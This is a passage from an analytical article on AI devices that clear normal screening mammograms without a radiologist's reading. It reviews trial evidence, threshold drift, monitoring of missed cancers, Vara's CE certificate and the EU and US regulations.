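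In *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) report 338 cancers among 53,043 women in the AI group (6.4 per 1,000) and 262 among 52,872 in the control group (5.0 per 1,000). Radiologists made 44.2% fewer readings in the AI group, and the share of healthy women recalled was nearly the same in both groups.

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that, over two years of follow-up, there were 82 interval cancers, which screening had missed, in the AI group and 93 in the control group. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) put the ratio of the two rates at 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18) in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The upper end is just below 1.20, the limit set by the trial's 20% margin. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and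 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?* that the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

This is strong evidence that one radiologist with AI support can replace two for most exams, but it doesn't show that the remaining radiologist is unnecessary. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, an interim analysis of the first 80,000 women by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, comes closest to addressing that question. It reports the cancers found at each score in the AI group. Radiologists found six cancers among 30,464 exams with scores of 1 to 7, 30 among 6,351 with scores of 8 or 9, and 208 among 2,875 with a score of 10.

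If nobody had read the exams with scores of 1 to 7, the AI group would have missed six of its 244 cancers, or 2.5%. It would still have found more than the 203 in the control group, with about 81% fewer readings than the control group instead of 44% fewer. The rate of 0.20 cancers per 1,000 low-scoring exams is close to the 0.19 for digital mammography in Córdoba, though the Córdoba figure is based on only two cancers.

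Two unaided radiologists would probably have found more than six cancers in these exams. Only one person read each exam, and that person knew the score was low. Lång and colleagues intended this knowledge to influence readers and expected it to reduce recalls of healthy women with low scores, but it could also have made radiologists pass over faint signs of cancer. The team didn't run the software on the control group's exams during the trial, so there is no matching count from readers who didn't know the score. The team planned to store the images for later analysis, which could provide that count.

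The interim analysis also found that 114 of the 440 women recalled after a score of 1 to 9 were recalled because they had reported a symptom, such as a lump. Image-reading software can't detect that reason for recall, so a programme with a rule-out device would need to ask about symptoms and send the exams of women who report any to a radiologist, whatever the score.

A randomised trial on the scale of MASAI would probably be too small to detect the harm from leaving these exams unread. The interim rate suggests that about eight cancers would be lost among the 53,043 women in the full AI group. If all eight surfaced within two years, interval cancers would rise from 82 to 90, still below the control group's 93. The upper confidence limit for the ratio would rise to about 1.29, so the trial would no longer meet its non-inferiority margin, but it wouldn't show harm either. To have an 80% chance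 of detecting a rise from 82 to 90, a trial would need about 1.1 million women in each group. Having radiologists read the low-scoring exams separately, as in Córdoba, reveals the cancers that would be lost and requires far fewer women.

The French study by Tourasse and colleagues is a weaker test, because it is retrospective and at least one radiologist had read every exam. Its results therefore concern the value of a second radiologist, not what happens when nobody reads the exam. In France, only exams that the first reader considers negative get a second reading. Murphy, in *AI triage tool slashes breast cancer screening workloads by 77%*, reports that the software rated 76.6% of 55,589 exams as low risk, so a programme could drop about 77% of second readings. Murphy also reports 183 additional recalls that led to 12 cancer diagnoses, one of them in the low-risk group. The article attributes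 these recalls to the AI, but software wouldn't normally recall a woman whom it rated as low risk, so they may have come from the human second readers. In that case, dropping second readings of low-risk exams would have missed one of the 12 cancers.

### PRAIM counted cancers behind the "normal" tag

In PRAIM, a German study by Eisemann and colleagues, radiologists still read the exams that the software tagged as normal. Each of the two readers could choose whether to use the AI viewer, which showed the tag. The viewer also had a "safety net", an alert that appeared when a radiologist was about to pass an exam that the software had classified as highly suspicious.

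Radiologists found 45 cancers among the 262,055 exams tagged normal, which is 0.17 per 1,000 exams and 1.6% of all 2,881 cancers. They also recalled 3,022 women without cancer from this group. If nobody had read these exams, the programme would have avoided about 67 false recalls for each cancer it missed. This trade-off is worthwhile at a relative utility of 32, as the newer Dutch data suggest, but not at the older estimate of 111.

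Of the 45 cancers, radiologists found 20 among the 154,891 tagged exams for which at least one of them used the AI viewer (0.13 per 1,000), and 25 among the 107,164 for which neither did (0.23 per 1,000). The tag may have made radiologists less careful, since half of their readings of tagged exams in the AI viewer took 16 seconds or less. But they recalled slightly more of these women than the control readers did (1.2% compared with 1.1%), which doesn't suggest that they simply trusted the tag. The difference in detection rates could also be due to chance or to which exams radiologists chose to open in each viewer.

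That choice also affects the study's main results. Some radiologists read the tagged exams in the AI viewer and then switched to their usual software for the rest, which left the control group with a larger share of difficult exams. Before adjustment, the AI group had 6.4 cancers and 44.5 recalls per 1,000 women, compared with 6.0 and 38.4 in the control group. Eisemann and colleagues adjusted for the imbalance by giving more weight to exams that, given their pair of readers and the software's tag, were about equally likely to end up in either group. After adjustment, the figures were 6.7 cancers and 37.4 recalls with AI, compared with 5.7 and 38.3 without. The adjustment more than doubled the relative gain in detection, from about 8% to 17.6%, and reversed the difference in recalls. A check with a placebo intervention found no sign of remaining bias, but its margin of error was about ten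 percentage points either way.

The team also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the tagged exams in the AI group. Detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, and recall 15.0% lower. As in Córdoba, most of this gain came from reading support. The safety net led to 204 cancer diagnoses, compared with the 20 cancers that the rule-out step would have lost. The fall from 17.6% to 16.7% shows the effect of rule-out on detection better than the comparison with unaided readers does.

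Eisemann and colleagues collected the data prospectively, but this scenario is still a simulation because the radiologists' worklists always included the tagged exams. The main analysis required only 200 days of follow-up, which is enough to confirm cancers found at screening but not to count interval cancers.

### What the noninferiority margins allow

The three studies counted cancers among low-scoring exams under different conditions:

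| | AITIC | MASAI, interim analysis | PRAIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-scoring exams | 19,917 | 30,464 | 262,055 |
| Share of all exams | 64% | 76% | 57% |
| Who read them | Two radiologists without AI | One radiologist who saw the score | Two radiologists, some of whom used the AI viewer |
| Cancers found among them | 11 | 6 | 45 |
| Cancers per 1,000 low-scoring exams | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Share of detected cancers (95% interval) | 5.6% (3%–10%) | 2.5% (0.9%–5.3%) | 1.6% (1.1%–2.1%) |
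| Noninferiority margin | 5% fewer detected cancers | 20% more interval cancers | 10% fewer detected cancers |

AITIC has the highest loss, but it is the only one of the three in which every low-scoring exam had two readings without AI. It also included tomosynthesis, which accounts for most of its lost cancers. PRAIM has by far the most precise estimate, but it used different software and had a lower rule-out rate.

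All three margins apply to the whole strategy, so a strategy can meet its margin even if rule-out misses many cancers, provided AI support finds enough others. In AITIC, ignoring sampling error, total detection would still have been within 5% of the standard strategy's if the unread exams had contained 50 of the cancers found by standard reading instead of 11. PRAIM's wider margin, 10% of the control group's rate, equals 0.57 cancers per 1,000 women, almost six times the 0.10 per 1,000 that radiologists found among tagged exams.

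*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* shows the same difficulty in ScreenTrustCAD, a paired trial in which AI replaced one of two radiologists. The trial's researchers also compared AI alone with standard double reading and found a detection ratio of 0.98 (0.93 to 1.04), which counted as noninferior. The ratio could be near 1 because the software and the radiologists found the same cancers, or because the software missed many of the radiologists' cancers and found a similar number of others. The review pools ScreenTrustCAD with MASAI and a Korean study of AI-supported single reading, but advises against using the pooled result because the three trials addressed different questions.

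A trial of a rule-out device therefore needs a second margin, for the share of radiologist-detected cancers in the unread exams. If that margin were 5%, PRAIM would pass, MASAI would narrowly fail because its confidence interval reaches 5.3%, and AITIC would clearly fail. Trials would also have to be larger, because with 198 cancers, as in Córdoba, the upper confidence limit stays below 5% only if the device misses no more than three. A device with a true miss rate of 2% would fail more often than not.

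## Thresholds, monitoring and authorisation in routine use

A trial tests a rule-out device at one threshold, on particular scanners and a particular group of women. Another clinic using the same software will give it different images, so the share of cancers that score below the threshold can change without anyone noticing.

### Why a threshold can fail at a new site

The device's score depends on how an image looks as well as on what is in the breast. X-ray detectors differ between manufacturers, and each machine runs software that adjusts the image's contrast and sharpness. Upgrading that software can shift the scores of all later exams, even if the screened population stays the same.

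Pedemonte and colleagues chose their thresholds on exams from Washington University and the British database, and used ONsite only for the final test. At the threshold meant to retain 99% of cancers, the device removed about half the share of exams at ONsite that it removed at the other two sources. That error was on the safe side, because it left more exams to read but the device removed none with cancers that radiologists had found.

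An error in the other direction saves more reading but loses more cancers. The San Francisco counts from Bernstein and colleagues show roughly how many. Suppose a new scanner lowers every score by 0.02 and the clinic keeps its threshold at 0.05. The device then removes all exams that would have scored up to 0.07 before, so the rule-out rate rises from 36% to 46% and the number of lost cancers rises from 30 to 46. If the scanner raised every score by 0.02 instead, the device would remove 21% of exams and lose 11 cancers.

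One remedy is to set a separate threshold for each site and scanner. RSNA's *Semiautonomous Deep Learning Breast Cancer Rule-out System for Screening Mammography*, a summary of the system that Pedemonte and colleagues tested, suggests considering this. However, each site would have few cancers on which to base its threshold. The 12 German sites in PRAIM each screened about 23,000 women a year and found about 144 cancers. To retain 98% of those cancers, a site would have to set its threshold using the scores of about three women.

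A site could instead choose the threshold that rules out the same share of exams as at other sites, which can be done without data on any cancer cases. This works if the scanner shifts all scores by a similar amount. But a site where more women have dense breasts or are attending for the first time should probably have a lower rule-out rate, and matching the other sites' rate would rule out riskier exams.

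Some reading aids already let clinics choose the threshold. AuntMinnie's *Lunit gets FDA nod for next-gen 3D mammography AI algorithm* (2026) describes a tomosynthesis aid with three options. A poor choice in a reading aid produces too many or too few marks on images that a radiologist reads anyway, whereas the threshold in a rule-out device determines which patients' images nobody checks.

The model that Pedemonte and colleagues tested uses the current images along with the woman's age, her earlier mammograms and the assessments of her earlier exams, where available. It has less information at a clinic whose patients had their previous screens elsewhere. Routine use could also change what the earlier assessments mean, because the device labels a ruled-out exam "negative", the same category that radiologists use. Unless the software distinguishes the device's assessments from radiologists'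 assessments, a "negative" that the device gave to a missed cancer would count as reassuring history at the woman's next screen.

Rule-out devices need separate validation on tomosynthesis, as the misses in AITIC suggest. *The Impact of Dense Breasts on the Stage of Breast Cancer* describes an earlier study by Romero-Martín and colleagues, in which AI reading alone had noninferior sensitivity and a lower recall rate on ordinary mammograms, but did not achieve both on tomosynthesis. It also describes a tomosynthesis system, tested by Shoshan and colleagues, that could have cut radiologists' workload by almost 40% while missing four of 459 detected cancers. A system can therefore perform well on tomosynthesis, but its results are weak evidence of how another system will perform.

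Age and prevalence also matter. Several European programmes are extending their age ranges, and younger women tend to have denser breasts and less cancer. Even if the device performs identically in a new population, doubling the prevalence roughly doubles the risk of cancer after a normal result.

### How an overall NPV hides a weak subgroup

Suppose a tenth of the women in the constructed cohort have extremely dense breasts, and the device performs much worse for them than for everyone else. The figures below are invented, but they give the same overall performance as before.

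| | Extremely dense breasts | All other women | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 10,000 | 90,000 | 100,000 |
| Cancers | 70 | 630 | 700 |
| Cancers ruled out | 18 | 17 | 35 |
| Sensitivity | 74.3% | 97.3% | 95.0% |
| Specificity | 40.0% | 62.2% | 60.0% |
| NPV | 99.55% | 99.97% | 99.94% |
| Cancers per 1,000 ruled-out exams | 4.5 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| LR− | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.08 |

The women with extremely dense breasts account for more than half of the missed cancers but only 7% of the ruled-out exams, so they barely affect the overall NPV. Their own NPV of 99.55% doesn't look alarming either, although ruling out their exams at random would give 99.3%.

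Low prevalence can also hide a weak result, because it raises the NPV for a subgroup such as younger women even if the device misses many of their cancers.

For each subgroup, researchers should report the rule-out rate, the number of cancers, the share of radiologist-detected cancers that the device rules out, and the number of cancers per 1,000 ruled-out exams alongside cancer prevalence. They should also report how many false recalls the device avoids, because a group could bear most of the harm but receive little of the benefit. Results are most likely to differ by breast density, age, ethnicity, first or later screen, exam type, and scanner model and software version.

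A single clinic can't produce such figures because they require too much data. By the rule of three, showing that sensitivity exceeds 95% takes 60 cancers with no misses. If a tenth of women have extremely dense breasts, a programme would have to screen about 86,000 women to get 60 cancers in that group alone.

### What a programme can see after it stops reading

Missed cancers are diagnosed later, either as interval cancers or, as Hovda and colleagues note, at a later stage in the next screening round. Until then, the programme has to rely on less direct signals.

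| Signal | What it can reveal | Delay | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-out rate and score distribution | New scanners, changed image processing, software faults, a different mix of women | Days | Worse ranking of cancers at an unchanged rule-out rate |
| Recall rate | Changes in how radiologists read retained exams | Weeks | Anything in the unread exams |
| Cancer detection rate | A large loss of cancers | Months | Small losses, or losses that better reading offsets |
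| Human reading of a random sample | Cancers that radiologists can see in ruled-out exams | Weeks to months | Cancers that the re-readers overlook |
| Interval cancers from a registry | Missed cancers that cause symptoms | One to three years, plus the registry's own delay | Slow-growing cancers |
| Cancers at the next screen | Missed cancers that grow slowly | One to three years | The difference between missed and new cancers, without a review of old images |

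The rule-out rate shows a change by far the fastest. A site the size of those in PRAIM screens about 460 women a week. If the device normally removes 57% of exams, random variation will usually move the weekly rate by no more than about five percentage points, so a jump to 67% would stand out within a week. The site should track each scanner separately, because a fault in one of several machines has a smaller effect on the overall rate.

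The rule-out rate contains no information about cancer. A software update could make the device worse at ranking cancers without changing the share of exams it removes, and every score chart would look normal. Running the device on a fixed set of old exams with known cancers after each update would catch this fault, but not a problem with a new scanner, because the old set has no images from it.

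Detection rates measure cancers found, but a single site finds too few for the rate to reliably show a loss from rule-out. At a site that finds 144 cancers a year, chance alone commonly moves the count by 12 or more. Losing 5.6% of them, as the rule-out step did in AITIC, would lower the count by eight. Across all 12 German sites, the same percentage loss would be about 97 of 1,729 cancers a year, which would probably be noticeable against a stable long-run average. However, AI support for the retained exams can hide even this larger loss if it starts at the same time as rule-out.

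A programme could also calculate Fan and colleagues' expected-utility score every quarter, using only recall and detection rates. However, it would be comparing the score with those from the years before the device was introduced, so any change in the women screened or their underlying cancer rate would also affect the result.

Registry linkage is the most accurate monitoring method, but it is slow. In the Norwegian data, the ruled-out women had 0.88 interval cancers per 1,000 when radiologists were still reading their exams. If nobody had read them and every cancer missed as a result had surfaced before the next screen, the rate would have been 1.03. A programme would need about 255,000 ruled-out exams to have an 80% chance of detecting that rise against a known baseline. The Norwegian study accumulated about 57,000 exams a year, so at a rule-out rate of 70%, reaching that number would take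 more than six years, plus two years of follow-up. Programmes can find a problem sooner if radiologists review the earlier screening images for each interval cancer, because a few obvious tumours in unread exams would justify an investigation before the rate had clearly changed.

### Re-reading 5% of 200,000 exams

The quickest way to find cancers among ruled-out exams is to have radiologists read a random sample. Suppose a programme has ruled out 200,000 exams, accepts one missed cancer per 1,000, and wants to know whether the true rate is two per 1,000. If radiologists read 5% of the exams, or 10,000, the sample will contain ten cancers on average at the accepted rate and 20 at double that rate.

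Actual counts follow a Poisson distribution around these averages, so the programme sets an alarm level high enough that an acceptable device would trigger it less than 5% of the time. If the re-readers saw every cancer, the alarm level would be 16, and a doubled rate would trigger it 84% of the time.

The re-readers will miss some cancers, and how many depends largely on which cancers are counted. In a San Francisco study with 12 months of follow-up, radiologists had recalled 30 of the 49 women (about 60%) whose cancers the device ruled out at a threshold of 0.05. In a Norwegian study with 24 months of follow-up, two radiologists had found only 107 of the 732 cancers (15%) in the lowest-scoring 70% of exams.

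| Share of cancers the re-readers find | Found on average at 1 per 1,000 | Found on average at 2 per 1,000 | Alarm level | Chance of detecting the doubling | Exams needed for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 20 | 16 | 84% | 9,100 |
| 60% | 6 | 12 | 11 | 65% | 15,200 |
| 15% | 1.5 | 3 | 5 | 18% | 61,000 |

A 5% sample is therefore nearly adequate if the figure of one missed cancer per 1,000 mostly counts visible tumours, and close to useless if it counts every cancer diagnosed over the next two years. The last row is probably more realistic for Europe. Radiologists in PRAIM found 0.17 cancers per 1,000 exams tagged normal, which would be 1.7 in a sample of 10,000. In that case the programme would have to re-read about 30% of its ruled-out exams.

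It is safer for the programme to report just the 12 cancers found, because cancers that a radiologist can see are the ones that the device has caused it to miss. The programme could estimate the total in the sample by dividing 12 by the share of cancers that re-readers find, but the result would be 20 if that share is 60% and 80 if it is 15%.

Reading 10,000 exams at 25 seconds each takes about 69 hours. If re-readers recalled 1.2% of the women, roughly the rate for tagged exams in PRAIM, assessing those 120 or so women at around an hour each would take about 120 hours.

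The sample can find more lost cancers if more of its exams come from just below the threshold. In San Francisco, exams with scores between 0.04 and 0.05 made up 18% of those ruled out but contained 40% of the lost cancers. Some of the sample should still come from the lowest scores, since a technical fault could give an obvious tumour a very low score. Mixing the sampled exams into the ordinary worklist without a label would also help, because radiologists may read an exam less carefully if they know it scored low.

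Re-reading mostly measures harm and prevents little of it. If the true rate were two per 1,000, the 200,000 women would have 400 cancers, and re-readers who find 60% of the cancers in a 5% sample would catch 12. Re-reading also can't reliably detect a rise in missed cancers at a single site. A typical PRAIM site would rule out about 13,000 exams a year, and a 5% sample of 650 would contain about one cancer even if the miss rate had doubled.

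### Vara's certificate

The certificate that Vara announced on 2 September 2026 puts "autonomous triage" in class IIb of the EU Medical Device Regulation, which MedTech Dive describes as medium to high risk. If the software classifies an exam as clearly normal, it may report the exam as normal without a radiologist reading it. At least one radiologist must read each of the remaining exams. According to The Next Web's *Vara wins world's first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone*, the certificate covers only organised population screening, and excludes diagnostic exams and women with symptoms.

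A certificate allows a company to sell the product for this use, but doesn't oblige or entitle any programme to adopt it. AuntMinnieEurope's *Vara nets CE certification for autonomous breast screening AI triage* notes that use is still subject to national guidelines. Jonas Muff, Vara's chief executive, doesn't expect programmes to switch immediately, and presents the certificate as something guideline writers and researchers can now work with.

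The words "at least one" matter because a programme might combine rule-out with the software's use as an independent second reader, for which Vara (2025) had already obtained a certificate. Nobody would read the clearly normal exams, and one radiologist would read the rest alongside the software. At PRAIM's tagging rate of 57%, this would cut radiologists' readings from 2,000 to about 430 per 1,000 women. But in both AITIC and PRAIM, two radiologists read the retained exams, so neither study shows how many cancers the combination would find.

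It is also unclear how far the certificate extends to tomosynthesis. Vara (2026) received a separate CE mark for its tomosynthesis software in June but did not specify in its September announcement whether autonomous triage covers both kinds of exam.

### ATMON and the return to full reading

Vara attributes the certificate mainly to a monitoring system called ATMON (Autonomous-Triage Monitoring). ATMON sets the threshold at each site and tracks scanner changes, software state and daily performance signals. In a longer post, Vara also lists cancer detection and recall rates. If the signals move outside preset limits, the site returns to full reading by radiologists. According to TechRepublic's *AI Can Now Clear Some Mammograms Without a Radiologist's Review*, the system can make this switch automatically.

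This monitoring is a sensible way to handle the threshold problem, because a scanner change or a sudden shift in scores shows up within days. It is less useful for finding missed cancers. Once a site stops reading the exams tagged normal, its detection and recall rates come only from the exams that radiologists still read, and one site has too few cancers to reveal a small drop in detection. Vara says that its monitoring links each prediction to clinical outcomes, but the outcome of an unread exam may not be known for years. The company does not state the limits that trigger a return to full reading or any plan for re-reading a sample.

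Going back to full reading also requires radiologists. A site that had cut its readings from 2,000 to 430 per 1,000 women would suddenly need almost five times as many readings. It may have adopted the software because it couldn't find enough radiologists. A programme would need an agreement with other sites or a plan for delaying results.

The switch protects only women screened afterwards. To help those whose exams the device removed while it was out of its limits, the site has to read their images. This takes little time if the site finds the fault quickly. A month of unread exams at a typical PRAIM site is about 1,100, which one radiologist can read in under eight hours.

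### Does PRAIM support unread exams?

Vara's announcement contains no sensitivity, NPV or rule-out rate for autonomous triage. The company instead cites PRAIM, which it calls "an important evidence base" for the certificate, and seven years of monitoring every case in clinical use.

The Next Web objects that PRAIM tested radiologists who read with AI support and chose when to use it. This objection is correct about the headline result, a 17.6% higher detection rate, which came mostly from reading support. MedTech Dive adds that the company funded the study.

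PRAIM nevertheless provides some evidence on the new use, because radiologists found 45 cancers among exams tagged normal. That figure is directly relevant if autonomous triage uses the same software version and threshold, but Vara hasn't said whether it does. A different threshold would change both the number of exams removed and the number of cancers among them.

AuntMinnie's *Radiologists and AI* covers an older retrospective evaluation, led by Christian Leibig of Vara, with test sets of 4,463 screen-detected cancers and about 100,000 normal exams. These sets contained no interval cancers, so they can't show the full risk after a normal result. At the time, the team said one advantage was that radiologists would keep final oversight of the exams the software triaged as normal.

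Vara replies that a fixed study can't guarantee later performance, since scanners, sites and populations change, and that continuous monitoring is the better safeguard. This argument has some force, and the company may hold much stronger evidence than it has published. It says its software handles more than 250,000 German screenings a month. If it tags 57% of them as normal and radiologists find cancer at the PRAIM rate, they would find about 24 cancers a month among tagged exams, or nearly 300 a year. That would be enough to estimate separate miss rates by age, breast density and scanner. Radiologists who saw the tag may have overlooked some cancers, so the rates would be slightly too low, but they would still be far more informative than anything now public.

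Publishing them would be even more important because this source of data disappears as rule-out devices are adopted and radiologists stop reading the exams that the software labels normal. Seven years of monitoring could reveal missed cancers only because radiologists were still reading those exams.

A notified body, one of the independent organisations that assess medical devices for the EU, has presumably seen more than the public has. The Next Web reports that Vara hasn't named the body.

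### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The AI Act classes AI in medical devices of this kind as high-risk, and Article 14 requires that people can effectively oversee such systems while they are in use. Oversight must be proportionate to the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting, but the Act doesn't require a person to check every result. It requires two people to confirm an individual result only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Leaving a mammogram unread therefore doesn't in itself breach Article 14.

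Under the article, the people in charge should also be able to notice malfunctions, override a result and stop the system. ATMON addresses noticing malfunctions and stopping the system for a whole site. Overriding an individual result is harder, because staff have no reason to doubt a normal result when nobody has seen the images. A programme would need rules that send certain exams to a radiologist regardless of score, such as those of women who report a lump, and a way for staff to request a reading.

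Vara's chief executive writes that the EU AI Act requires continuous oversight, but The Next Web reports that the EU has postponed this requirement for AI in medical devices to 2 August 2028. Until then, the Medical Device Regulation and national screening rules govern the unread exams.

### The American rules

In the United States, the FDA appears not to have authorised any mammography rule-out device as of early December 2026. The regulations for triage tools and reading aids leave the radiologist's reading in place, as do recent clearances. The FDA cleared MammoSightAI in May as prioritisation software (FDA, 2026). Another triage tool, VinDr-Mammo, doesn't remove images from the physician's worklist, according to the FDA summary copied by Innolitics. Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears DeepHealth's AI that Can Predict Five-Year Breast Cancer Risk* (2026) reports a November clearance for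 software that predicts a woman's future risk, which is a different task from declaring her current exam normal.

FDA authorisation alone wouldn't be enough, because the Mammography Quality Standards Act (MQSA) also governs every American facility that performs mammograms. eCFR's *Quality standards* sets out the detailed rules. The facility must write a report on each exam and name the physician who interpreted it. That physician needs a state medical licence, either board certification or at least three months of formal training in mammography, 60 hours of education in the field and, in most cases, 240 exams read under supervision. The rules don't provide for exams interpreted only by software, so a facility couldn't issue a compliant report on a ruled-out exam.

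A facility also could not use a triage tool as a rule-out device on its own initiative, because devices used in mammography must have FDA authorisation for that intended use. The experience requirement might also need attention. Physicians must read at least 960 exams every 24 months to stay qualified, and someone who now reads 2,400 in that time would drop to 600 if a device removed three-quarters of them.

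Some hospital managers want the rules to change. Mitchell Katz of NYC Health + Hospitals is prepared to replace radiologists with AI in some circumstances once regulation permits it, according to Radiology Business' *CEO of America's largest public hospital system says he's ready to replace*. The two main American radiology societies took the opposite view in an earlier letter to the FDA. AuntMinnie's *ACR, RSNA call on FDA to hold off on autonomous AI* quotes their argument that such software "should not be implemented at this time" and reports their demand for more rigorous testing and surveillance.

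The monitoring that MQSA now requires would work poorly for a rule-out device. Each facility must audit its results at least once a year, using the recall rate, the cancer detection rate and the share of women with positive mammograms who turn out to have cancer. In San Francisco, ruling out 36% of exams would have lowered the recall rate from 8.7% to 6.5% and raised the share of recalled women who had cancer from 7.2% to 9.2%. The detection rate would have fallen from 6.3 to 6.0 per 1,000, too small a change for most facilities to distinguish from chance. A facility must review a former patient's earlier mammograms if it learns she has cancer, but it doesn't have to search a cancer registry for women whose results it reported as normal.
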